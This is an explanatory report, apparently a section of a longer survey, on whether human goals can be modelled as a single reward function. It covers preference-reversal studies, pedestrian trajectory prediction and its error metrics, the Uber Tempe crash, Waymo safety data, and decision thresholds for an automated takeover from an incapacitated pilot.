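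One way to solve the dishwasher problem is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can describe any set of deterministic policies. For the dishwasher, one reward could give a point for each kind of item on the top shelf, and another could give a point for each kind on the bottom. An arrangement is acceptable if it scores at least 1 on both.

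### Five conditions for a single reward

The reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) attribute to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, they define goals as preferences between whole histories of events, without reference to any environment. They proved that a person's preferences fit a Markov reward exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. The examples in the table are invented.

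| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person ranks any two prospects or is indifferent between them | Being unable to rank safety against independence |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Preferring tea to water, water to coffee and coffee to tea |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change their order | Preferring a certain $100 to an 80 per cent chance of $130, but a 20 per cent chance of $130 to a 25 per cent chance of $100 |
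| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of injury, however tiny, for a shorter walk |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories can shrink the difference between them but not reverse it | Wanting the glasses on whichever shelf the mugs are not |

With u for the value of a history, the last condition says that for any first step t,

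u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. If A is "glasses on top" and B is "glasses on the bottom", the left side has to be negative after the mugs go on top and positive after they go on the bottom. The bracket on the right is the same in both cases, so no γ(t) makes this possible.

Everyday choices most plausibly break this last condition, because what people want next often depends on what they have just done. Someone who had soup for lunch may not want it again for dinner. There is also good evidence against independence, though it comes mainly from gambles with stated odds. The prospect-theory estimates that explained the choice of a certain $100 also predict the pair of choices in the table. Completeness fails in hard choices between unlike values, so *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward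 hypothesis has to reject goals that can't be compared.

Breaking the last condition weakens the case for a single reward the least. Bowling and colleagues show that the other four conditions guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for a step is the value of the history with that step minus the value of the history before it. A defender of the single reward can then include the relevant history in the state. In the dishwasher example, this adds one fact, which shelf the mugs are on.

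They also argue that experiments on irrational behaviour don't refute the hypothesis, because people can have coherent goals and pursue them badly. Even if that is true, a robot has to infer the goals from what people do and say. If the ranking it infers depends on how it asks, it needs a way to decide which answer reveals the goal.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they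 would sell each one.

Of the 173 people, 127 asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. If they had used a single ranking for both answers, they would have asked more for the bet they had chosen. The researchers then repeated the experiment with buying prices and with real money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a repeat with customers of a Las Vegas casino.

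| Experiment | People | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| Real bets in a casino, selling prices | 44 | 81% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of the choices of each kind. Random slips are unlikely to explain such a lopsided pattern. People were not indifferent between the bets either, since in the first experiment those who chose the safer bet rated the strength of their preference at 3.1 out of 4 on average, whether or not their prices later contradicted it. The effect has persisted through decades of further research, though it is less common when the pricing method is more like a choice between two options.

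A robot using Jeon and colleagues' method would treat the choice and the price as evidence about the same reward. Suppose it starts with even odds on which bet is worth 1 more to the person, and uses β = 1 for both kinds of answer. The choice raises the probability that they prefer the safer bet to 0.73, and the price lowers it back to 0.5, so two clear answers leave the robot's estimate where it started.

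A defender of a single reward function can attribute the inconsistency to how people price bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. In the casino, they tested this explanation on bets that lose money on average. It predicts that people will start from the amount they could lose, and so price the long shot too low. As predicted, after choosing the long shot from such a pair, players priced the safer bet higher in 85 of 112 cases. This supports the explanation more strongly than the original bets could, because it correctly predicted behaviour in a new kind of situation.

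### Adding an option nobody needs

Under the noisily rational formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer, because each option is weighted only by its own value. This is easy to test. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) gave one group of 106 people a choice of two Minolta cameras, and gave another group of 115 the same two plus a more expensive model.

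| Price of the camera | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer | Share if the ratio had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $169.99 | 50% | 22% | 39.5% |
| $239.99 | 50% | 57% | 39.5% |
| $469.99 | – | 21% | 21% |

The expensive camera took buyers from the cheapest camera, not the middle one. Differences in taste between people could change the ratio even if everyone had a fixed ranking, but the expensive camera should then have taken buyers mainly from the middle one, which it resembles more.

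Adding an inferior option can have a similar effect. When people could choose either $6 or a Cross pen, 36 per cent took the pen. When another group was also offered an unattractive second pen, 46 per cent took the Cross pen and 2 per cent took the other one. The increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, the correction that Bobu and colleagues proposed for similar options would have predicted a decrease, because it lowers the weight of an option that resembles another.

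One objection is that shoppers may learn something about the other options from a new one. Simonson and Tversky therefore showed everyone five microwave ovens before offering them two or three to choose from. The share of people choosing an oven at 35 per cent off still rose from 43 to 60 per cent when the choice also included a similar one at 10 per cent off.

Past offers also affected people's choices. People chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or music. When earlier offers had traded a coupon against $5, they later took the gift with more cash 73 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when the rate had been $15. A robot that learns by asking people to compare options may therefore influence later answers through its earlier questions.

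Attempts to replicate the effect of inferior options have had mixed results. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, report that other researchers found no effect with film titles or pictures of fruit, and could not reproduce earlier findings with physical objects, including those of Simonson and Tversky. They then ran a much larger test, using a plan the journal had accepted in advance. Of the 2,293 participants, 1,996 chose among three versions of products such as flats and laptops, one of them inferior to another.

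The effect appeared with both numbers and bar charts, although its strength depended on the type of display and the order of the options. The test didn't cover the camera effect, and it described every product by just two attributes. A pedestrian looking for a gap in traffic doesn't see options laid out so neatly. The findings are more relevant to a robot that shows its owner a short list of plans, since the list may affect which plan the owner picks.

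### A separate reward for each room

Engineers have a related problem when they write a reward by hand. They adjust the weights until the robot behaves well in one room, and then it misbehaves in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested whether it is easier to write a separate reward for each environment and have the robot combine them.

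The robot treats each written reward as evidence about one true reward:

P(written reward | true reward, room) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the path that the written reward produces in that room)

It multiplies these probabilities across rooms. In a room without a vase, the robot takes the same path whatever weight the designer gives to vases, so it learns nothing about vases from that room. A simple average of the weights would have counted the vase slider's setting in that room as the designer's preference, even if the designer had never moved it.

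Thirty participants tried both methods on grids of coloured squares, and 60 tried them on a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant used sliders to set the reward weights for a small set of environments, both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. The researchers then measured regret, the true reward the robot lost, in environments the participants had not seen. On average, setting separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Participants also found separate rewards easier to set.

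The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were simple with either method, and with all five, the designer had to consider every feature at once with both.

People did better with a different reward for each context, but the robot combined those rewards into one that worked in new environments, so the result doesn't necessarily favour the critics. A single reward that fit every context had to exist, because Ratner and colleagues generated the desired paths from a hidden reward and asked people to match them. The study therefore can't show whether people have a single reward of their own. But because people wrote different rewards in different contexts while pursuing one unchanging aim, it does show that differences between inferred rewards don't prove that a person's wants have changed.

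Recent work on robots has a similar gap. *CRED* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of simulated robot paths, then ran the inferred rewards on physical robots. It gave participants instructions that defined a correct answer, such as that driving over grass might use more energy, and scored the learned reward by its correlation with that answer. This score gives little evidence about whether the participants' own preferences would carry over to another place.

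*GIFT* (2026) attributes many failures in new settings to the learning process. With limited data, a robot may learn a feature that happened to accompany success. For example, it may learn to avoid laptops because some people happened to avoid one while carrying a cup. *GIFT* proposes inferring a higher-level intent from the demonstrations and applying that in the new setting.

### Writing the context into the state

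The usual defence against these examples is that the designer left something out of the state. The value of a shelf depends on where the mugs are, and the value of a camera depends on what else is in the shop. Once the state includes these facts, one reward function can represent every preference, including the switching intentions and social norms that critics propose instead.

Including context in the state makes the number of states grow very quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person is late, carrying something or with a child, multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maze in the experiments by Baker and colleagues had 153 squares, which would become 156,672 states. Including the history adds even more, because with nine possible actions at each step, there are 59,049 possible sequences of five steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that a machine can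 learn rewards that depend on history.

A large number of states is not a problem if a short rule covers them all. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) looks for such rules by learning how context changes the importance of each feature. The robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a feature, such as distance from a stove. It can then use what it learns about that feature in other tasks.

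For example, suppose a reward has four features and the context has ten yes-or-no facts. A separate set of weights for every context would contain 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers. If each fact multiplies each weight by a separate factor, four weights and 40 factors are enough. This reduction disappears if the facts interact, for example if a hot stove matters much more when a child is in the kitchen. The paper's user study also found that people differ in how context affects their preferences, so the robot may need to learn the factors for each user.

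A reward at the other extreme lists the right action for every context. Like the reward that gives a point for each observed action, it fits any behaviour but can't predict anything new. Someone who defends a single reward function by adding a fact to the state after each failed prediction is moving towards this list. With such a list, it makes little difference whether the person has one reward that depends on context or a different reward in every context.

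### Leaving a context out of the data

The test between the two sides is how well each side's model predicts behaviour in a context that was not in its data. A researcher could record the same people in an office, a station and a hospital corridor, fit each model to two of these places, and measure the probability it assigned to what people did in the third. Each side would have to decide beforehand which facts about the context to include and how to combine them.

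The camera experiment can serve as a small version of this test. The noisily rational formula, fitted to the choices of people who saw two cameras, predicts that those two cheaper models will stay equally popular when a third is added. Among people who saw all three and chose one of the cheaper two, this forecast has an average logarithmic loss of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for a forecast of the true split, 28 to 72. A reward with separate values for every set of cameras could not produce a forecast, because it would have no values for the new set.

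A rule about context can do better. Simonson and Tversky proposed that people avoid extreme options, which correctly implies that the middle camera gains. But they had to change this rule too, because in several of their tests people avoided the lowest-quality option but not the highest-priced one. They could only speculate about why. Critics of the single reward can revise their models after the fact as easily as its defenders can.

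Existing studies of movement and robots fall short of this test. Ziebart and colleagues predicted new taxi trips, but in the same city, and participants in Ratner and colleagues' study were matching someone else's reward. A proper test would study people pursuing their own aims in a new setting that differs in ways likely to matter, such as how crowded it is or how much of a hurry people are in.

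If a reward fails the test, the person may have wanted something different in the new place, or the machine may have learned the wrong reward in the old ones. As the lift example showed, several rewards can fit behaviour in one building perfectly but predict different behaviour in the next. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can fit a single reward to all the places, including the one left out, and compare it with a separate reward for each. β should be free to vary between places, since someone in a hurry may make more mistakes while wanting the same thing. If the single reward explains behaviour almost as well, the person may have been consistent, and the machine needed more varied data. If it does much worse, no reward built from those features describes the person in every place, and anyone defending a single reward has to name the missing feature and test it somewhere new.

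## Which models predict where a pedestrian will walk?

Pedestrians mostly walk in straight lines at a steady speed, and almost any model can predict that. A predictor for a car also has to handle someone turning, stopping or stepping off the kerb. These changes are harder to predict because the car can't detect the person's destination, and the person may be reacting to other people or to the car itself. The sudden changes that matter most for safety are also rare, so recordings contain few examples to learn from.

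People also find it hard to predict where a pedestrian will walk. The Intelligent Cognitive Ergonomics Lab's *Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes* (2026) describes a viewer watching a video, filmed from a car, of a pedestrian standing between two lanes of traffic. At first the viewer wasn't sure whether the pedestrian would cross in front of the car. After five seconds the viewer thought not, but after seven thought so, because the pedestrian had started moving back and forth. Before nine seconds the viewer changed back to no, as the pedestrian ran to the other side of the road. According to the lab, prediction models are less accurate when behaviour changes suddenly and when predicting two to six seconds ahead. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers between 28 and 83 metres in that time.

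### Working back from possible destinations

Ziebart and colleagues, who had predicted the routes of taxi drivers, applied the same maximum-entropy method to people walking indoors in *Planning-Based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009). They learned a reward from recorded walks, using features of the map such as nearby obstacles. Since the destination is hidden, the method gives each possible destination g a probability based on the path so far:

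P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(R(path so far) + V(here, g) − V(start, g))

R is the reward for the path already walked. V(here, g) combines the rewards of all routes from the current position to g. It is close to the reward of the best route when that route is much better than the others.

Suppose the reward is minus the distance walked, and a person starts ten metres from both a desk and a kitchen. After walking four metres, they are six metres from the desk and nine from the kitchen. If we consider only the shortest routes, the exponent is −4 − 6 + 10 = 0 for the desk and −4 − 9 + 10 = −3 for the kitchen. The desk is now about 20 times as likely, because a person heading for the kitchen would have made a three-metre detour.

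The method then predicts a spread of routes to each destination and weights them by these probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues used the forecasts to plan robot movements that got in people's way less. Like other reward models, the method can make new forecasts when someone moves the furniture. But it predicts each person's route from the map and their own path, so it leaves out how they respond to the robot.

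### The straight line as a rival

Researchers usually score a forecast with two numbers. If eₜ is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at step t, and the forecast has T steps, then

average displacement error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

final displacement error = e_T

The simplest serious predictor, the constant-velocity model, assumes that a person will keep the speed and direction calculated from their last two positions. If they do, its error is zero. If someone walking at 1.4 metres per second turns left at a right angle one second into a three-second forecast, the errors at one, two and three seconds are 0, 1.98 and 3.96 metres. The average error is therefore 1.98 metres and the final error is 3.96 metres.

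*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2020) found that this rule could outperform the leading neural networks of the time on standard recordings of pedestrians, even though the networks were given more of each person's past movement and some were also given the movements of people nearby. The researchers concluded that the earlier movements were irrelevant and the interactions between pedestrians too complex to predict. The networks had also learned the layout of the places in their training data, which made them less accurate in other places.

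A straight-line prediction can have a low average error without using any goal or reward, so a low average error is weak evidence that a reward model or a network captures what people want. The error may be low only because most people in the recordings kept walking straight ahead.

Scores also depend on how many guesses a predictor may make. Many studies allow 20 and count only the one closest to what the person did. This is a reasonable way to check whether a model can produce the right path, but a car has to act before it is clear which of the 20 guesses is closest.

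### Whose reward is it?

Two recent studies describe their methods as inverse reinforcement learning, but they mean very different things by a reward.

In *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura (2026) retrained STGAT, a 2019 neural network that accounts for how people in a scene affect one another. STGAT observes eight positions for each person and predicts the next 12. The researchers treated the recorded walks as expert demonstrations, defined the "reward" as the squared distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and trained the network to minimise it. The table gives average results over five standard sets of recordings.

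| How the researchers trained the network | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | 0.580 | 1.182 |
| A basic reinforcement learning algorithm | 0.599 | 1.220 |
| The best version of a more advanced algorithm | 0.543 | 1.130 |
| Supervised learning that treats each step as a separate decision | 0.544 | 1.165 |

This reward is only a training signal. It has no term for reaching a shop or keeping clear of a car, and calculating it requires the person's future path, which a car approaching a crossing doesn't have. It resembles the earlier reward that gives a point for every action a person took. In the last row, training without reinforcement learning achieved nearly all of the improvement in average error, but only about a third of the improvement in final error. The study is useful evidence about how to train a network, but it doesn't test whether pedestrians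 maximise anything.

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) inferred what walkers might care about. Their reward function has terms for distance to the goal, distance from other people and the effort of changing speed or direction. Instead of fitting one set of weights to everyone, as earlier methods did, they fitted a separate set to each walker, since one person may be in a hurry and another may dislike close encounters.

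The method treats the crowd as a game in which the best path for each person depends on everyone else's. It predicts all the paths together, compares their features with those of the recorded paths, and adjusts one person's weights, then repeats this for each person in turn. The calculation tends to fail when people walk straight at a steady speed, because the approximate cost function is then almost flat. The researchers prevent this by adjusting the spread of each walker's predicted actions, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

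They tested the method on the same five sets of recordings and on Speedway, which they recorded at a busy campus junction. The table gives average and final errors in metres. The first column shows the mean over the five older sets.

| Predictor | Older recordings | Speedway |
|---|---|---|
| One reward shared by all walkers | 0.52 / 1.17 | 0.40 / 0.80 |
| A separate reward for each walker | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.60 |
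| Trajectron++, a neural network | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.75 |
| Expert-Goals, a neural network | 0.19 / 0.36 | 0.29 / 0.69 |

A reward-based model can compete with neural networks at predicting where pedestrians will walk, which is the best recent result in favour of reward functions. But it supports individual rewards less clearly than it seems to, because the method both gives each person a separate reward and predicts how people respond to one another, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Chandra and colleagues argue that a shared reward works reasonably well in sparse crowds and fails in dense ones. Yet their method helped more on the sparser recordings, where it cut the average error by more than half, than on Speedway, where it cut the error by about a third. In the abstract they claim more than a twofold improvement on Speedway, but the scores in the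 paper show a ratio of about 1.5.

The Speedway data are also limited, because the researchers formed all 500 groups of three from the 20 recorded walks they kept, five in each of four directions. Choosing three directions and one walk from each gives exactly 500 combinations, so many of the groups may contain people who never met. The method would also be difficult to use in a car, because it assumes that each walker's goal is known and learns their weights from demonstrations, and a car has neither for a stranger at the kerb.

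### Where the walker is looking

Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, tested whether a person's gaze helps predict where they will walk. Fifty-one people wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a simulated shopping street while automated shuttles approached at 15 kilometres an hour. The shuttles came from different angles, alone or in pairs, and yielded in only some trials.

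People's paths depended heavily on whether the shuttle yielded. They crossed in front of the first shuttle in 261 of 266 trials when it yielded and in 82 of 271 when it didn't. A model that doesn't include the vehicle's own plan would therefore lack useful information that the vehicle already has.

The researchers trained a neural network, which has no reward function, to predict the next two seconds of a pedestrian's movement from the previous two. The basic version used the person's movements and distance from the shuttles, and its final error was 23.9 centimetres.

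| Information added | Final error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Head direction | 23.2 cm | 3.0% |
| Gaze direction | 23.0 cm | 4.0% |
| Context, such as approach angle and whether the shuttle yields | 22.7 cm | 5.2% |
| Gaze direction and context | 21.9 cm | 8.5% |

Gaze and context seem to carry different information, since their combined benefit is close to the sum of their separate benefits. Gaze helped most when the shuttle approached at 45 degrees and people had to turn their eyes to find it. Context slightly increased the error in predictions half a second and one second ahead, but reduced it from one and a half seconds onward, where a person's recent movement is a poorer guide.

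The best version reduced the final error by only two centimetres, and when it did worse than the basic one, the person had typically changed course suddenly. Street cameras can't measure gaze as precisely as a headset, although head direction gave much of the same benefit. Changing the score affected the results far more than adding any new information did. When Li and colleagues counted only the best of 20 guesses, the final error of the basic version fell from 23.9 to 11.2 centimetres.

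The network's error rose slightly when its input included whether the person was looking at a shuttle, but fell when the input included the exact direction of their gaze. Knowing what someone is looking at may not help much in predicting their next steps, and it doesn't show whether they have recognised a danger.

### Has the person noticed the car?

Suppose two people step into the road in front of a car, and their first steps look identical. One has seen the car, judged the gap and will hurry if the car gets too close, while the other is distracted and will keep the same pace. A model should therefore predict their movements differently.

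Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2023), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, add this difference to the noisily rational model. Leaving out some constant weights, a person's cost for an action is

cost = goal cost + λ × danger cost

where λ is 1 for someone who takes the danger into account and 0 for someone who doesn't. The goal cost falls as the person nears the far side, and the danger cost rises as they near the car. The car knows both costs and infers λ from the person's movements with Bayes' rule. Like the model of limited attention described earlier, this one keeps the person's aim and changes only what they take into account.

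In an invented example, stepping forward is worth 1 to a pedestrian, or 1 − 3 = −2 if they take the danger into account, and standing still is worth 0. At β = 1, a pedestrian who is aware of the danger steps forward with probability 0.12, and an unaware one with probability 0.73. If the car starts with a 0.5 probability that the pedestrian is aware, seeing one step lowers that probability to 0.14 and raises the predicted probability of another step from 0.43 to 0.65. A model without λ that always counted the danger would have kept the prediction at 0.12 and treated the first step as a random error.

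The car can also test whether the pedestrian is aware of it. When the risk of a collision starts to restrict its plan, it gives a warning signal. If the person stops or hurries, the car treats them as aware and can carry on. If they don't react, it prepares to stop.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues simulated 1,000 pedestrians. Half were aware of the danger, a quarter ignored it throughout, and a quarter were unaware until the warning. The warning reduced the number of slowdowns by the car by about 90 per cent and the number of full stops by about 70 per cent. Compared with a car using the confidence-tracking method from the drone experiment, it also made about half as many slowdowns and 70 per cent fewer full stops.

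These figures depend on the simulated people behaving as the car's model predicts. The researchers also defined the third group as people who respond to the warning, so the study can't show how many real pedestrians would. They allowed the car a collision probability of up to 10 per cent at each predicted moment, ten times the limit in the drone experiment. That limit may suit a comparison of methods, but it would be far too high for a car on a real street.

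Setting λ = 0 also fails to distinguish between someone who hasn't seen the car, a child who doesn't understand the danger, and an adult who has seen the car and expects it to give way. They may walk alike at first. But a horn could alert the first person and have no effect on the child, and the adult will probably jump back if the car doesn't slow down.

Even an aware person can be hard to predict if they notice late. In one simulation, the pedestrian realised the danger early and ran back to the pavement when they had slightly misjudged where the car was, but ran forward when the misjudgement was larger.

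### Large errors at a junction

In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) trained networks on drone recordings of one junction without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. The networks predicted 2.4 seconds ahead from 1.6 seconds of movement. Besides the usual scores, such as average error, they counted the forecasts with errors of more than one metre.

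The model was an ordinary network with two changes. Training gave 20 per cent more weight to errors of more than one metre along either axis. The network's inputs also included whether the person was in one of four crossing areas and the time to collision with up to nine vehicles. Time to collision is how long the person and a vehicle would take to meet if neither changed speed or direction.

| Network | Average error | Final error | Final errors over 1 m |
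|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 12.7% |
| Positions only, with more weight on large errors | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 10.2% |
| The same weighting, with crossing areas and time to collision | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 9.6% |

The best network's final error averaged less than half a metre, but almost one forecast in ten missed by more than a metre. Those misses averaged 1.54 metres, which can be the difference between the pavement and a traffic lane. The researchers started a new forecast every fifth of a second, so the forecasts overlap and one unexpected turn may account for several misses.

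The study reports no constant-velocity result. It does include a simpler network for comparison, but that network's average final error was 89.6 metres. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers only 3.4 metres in the time available, so predicting that everyone would stand still would have been far more accurate. Beating that network therefore doesn't show how a good network compares with a constant-velocity prediction. Avineri and colleagues also caution that the one-metre limit is their own choice and that fewer large errors need not mean fewer crashes.

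Average errors hide rare failures because most cases are easy. If one person in 20 makes the right-angle turn described earlier and the rest walk straight on, the constant-velocity rule misses every turn by almost four metres, but its average final error is only 0.20 metres. That is less than half the final error of the best network at the Aachen junction. The scores also ignore the direction of an error. A forecast that puts someone a metre too far along the pavement gets the same score as one that puts them on the pavement when they are a metre into the road.

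A good average score doesn't show that a forecast's probabilities are right. A planner that accepts a 1 per cent risk of collision needs events forecast at 1 per cent to happen about once in 100 times. Recordings also don't show how people would have reacted if a car had acted on the forecast. The learned predictor in the merging study had the same weakness.

A model that predicts well in one place may not do so in another. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) built *STEP*, a platform that trains and tests predictors of road users under the same conditions. It can hold back whole locations or the most safety-critical scenes for testing. They report that current models are vulnerable when the test data differ from the training data, and when another road user moves in a way designed to mislead them. They also note that studies calculate the same score in different ways. The work by Sukup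 and colleagues may be an example, since its appendix defines both errors with squared distances but without the usual square root.

### The Tempe crash

These scores all assume that the software has recognised a pedestrian and followed their movement. The software did neither when a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software did.

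| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
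| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted movement partly by giving each object a goal that suited its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

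The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her a crossing goal, because it did so only for pedestrians near a crosswalk. If it had tracked her continuously as a pedestrian, it could still have extended her path, roughly as the constant-velocity rule does. That would probably have worked well, because she was crossing the car's path at a fairly steady pace. The goal-based part of the prediction contributed to her death by ruling out what she was actually doing, which is the same problem of a missing hypothesis as in the kerb example.

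The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard. The car hit her at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour.

Prediction was only part of what went wrong. The Board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its operators. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system while Uber's own software was driving.

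### Driverless cars on public roads

Crash records show whether a whole vehicle hurts people, which displacement errors can't. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimated that Waymo's driverless cars in several American cities had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

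This is much stronger evidence of safety than a low error on recorded walks, although the researchers worked for Waymo and had to estimate the human rate from police and other records. It is weak evidence for any particular predictor, because a car can avoid pedestrians by driving slowly, seeing in every direction or braking early, even if its forecasts are mediocre. The total is also a poor measure of safety in unusual situations, which make up a small share of the miles.

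In January 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. Waymo also estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

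Waymo's comparison concerns how quickly a driver would have reacted once the child was visible. The investigators also set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough before then, given that it was near a school at drop-off time. A predictor that extends observed movement could not have forecast the path of a child the car hadn't yet detected. The car could only have slowed down beforehand in case there was a child behind the parked vehicle.

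## When should a machine take over from an incapacitated pilot?

A pilot who stops answering the radio may be unconscious, but the radio may also have failed, or the pilot may be too busy to talk. A steep dive may mean that the pilot has blacked out, is diving on purpose or intends to crash. A machine that can take the controls has to act on such evidence before anyone knows what it means.

Pilots have gone silent for very different reasons. In October 1999, the two pilots of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart answered no calls for nearly four hours before the plane crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner left calls unanswered while he deliberately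 flew it into the French Alps. In December 2025, the pilots of a small aircraft over Colorado lost contact with controllers, but its operator says they were awake and wearing oxygen masks.

### How sure the machine has to be

Suppose the machine gives a probability p to the pilot being incapacitated. F is the cost of taking over from a pilot who is fine, and M is the cost of failing to take over from one who isn't. If correct decisions cost nothing, taking over has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving the pilot in control has an expected cost of pM. Taking over is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

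p > F / (F + M)

If a missed takeover is 100 times as bad as a needless one, the machine should take over when the probability that the pilot is incapacitated exceeds 1/101, or about 0.0099. The formula assumes that a takeover always saves the aircraft. If it works only with probability s, sM replaces M and the threshold rises.

To find p, the machine can multiply the odds of incapacitation before any evidence by a likelihood ratio for each observation. This ratio is how many times more likely the observation is with an incapacitated pilot than with a capable one. In an invented example, the starting odds are 1 to 100,000. An incapacitated pilot never answers the radio, and a capable one misses one call in five, so silence has a ratio of 5. The pilot must then acknowledge an alert that cabin pressure is falling. Incapacitated pilots fail to respond 99 per cent of the time and capable ones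 0.1 per cent of the time, a ratio of 990.

If the two observations are independent given the pilot's condition, the odds become 5 × 990 / 100,000 = 0.0495, and p is 0.0495 / 1.0495, or about 0.047.

| Evidence | Probability of incapacitation | Above the threshold of 0.0099? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.00005 | No |
| Unanswered alert | 0.0098 | No, but only just |
| Both | 0.047 | Yes |

With both observations, the machine should take over even though the pilot is probably well. In 100 such cases, about 95 takeovers would be needless and would cause a total loss of 95F, while the other five would prevent a total loss of 500F.

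The assumption of independence matters a great deal because a capable pilot struggling with a pressure failure might miss the alert and the radio call for the same reason. If every capable pilot who missed the alert also missed the call, missing the call would add no information. The probability would stay at 0.0098, and the machine should leave the pilot in control. So the decision can depend on how capable pilots behave in a rare emergency, which few recordings show.

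A button that lets the pilot cancel the takeover lowers F, because a needless takeover may then cause a few seconds of distraction instead of a diverted flight. It doesn't change M for an unconscious pilot, who can't press it. If F falls to a tenth of its former value, the threshold falls to about 0.001, and the unanswered alert is enough by itself to justify a takeover. But a pilot who intends to crash would also press the button, and one confused by lack of oxygen might too.

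This calculation needs probabilities for specific causes, which a fall in β, the drone's measure of confidence in its model, can't supply.

### Waiting until a capable pilot would have acted

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that can save an unconscious pilot without detecting that the pilot is unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery manoeuvre immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system does nothing until the predicted path would no longer clear the ground by a set margin. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

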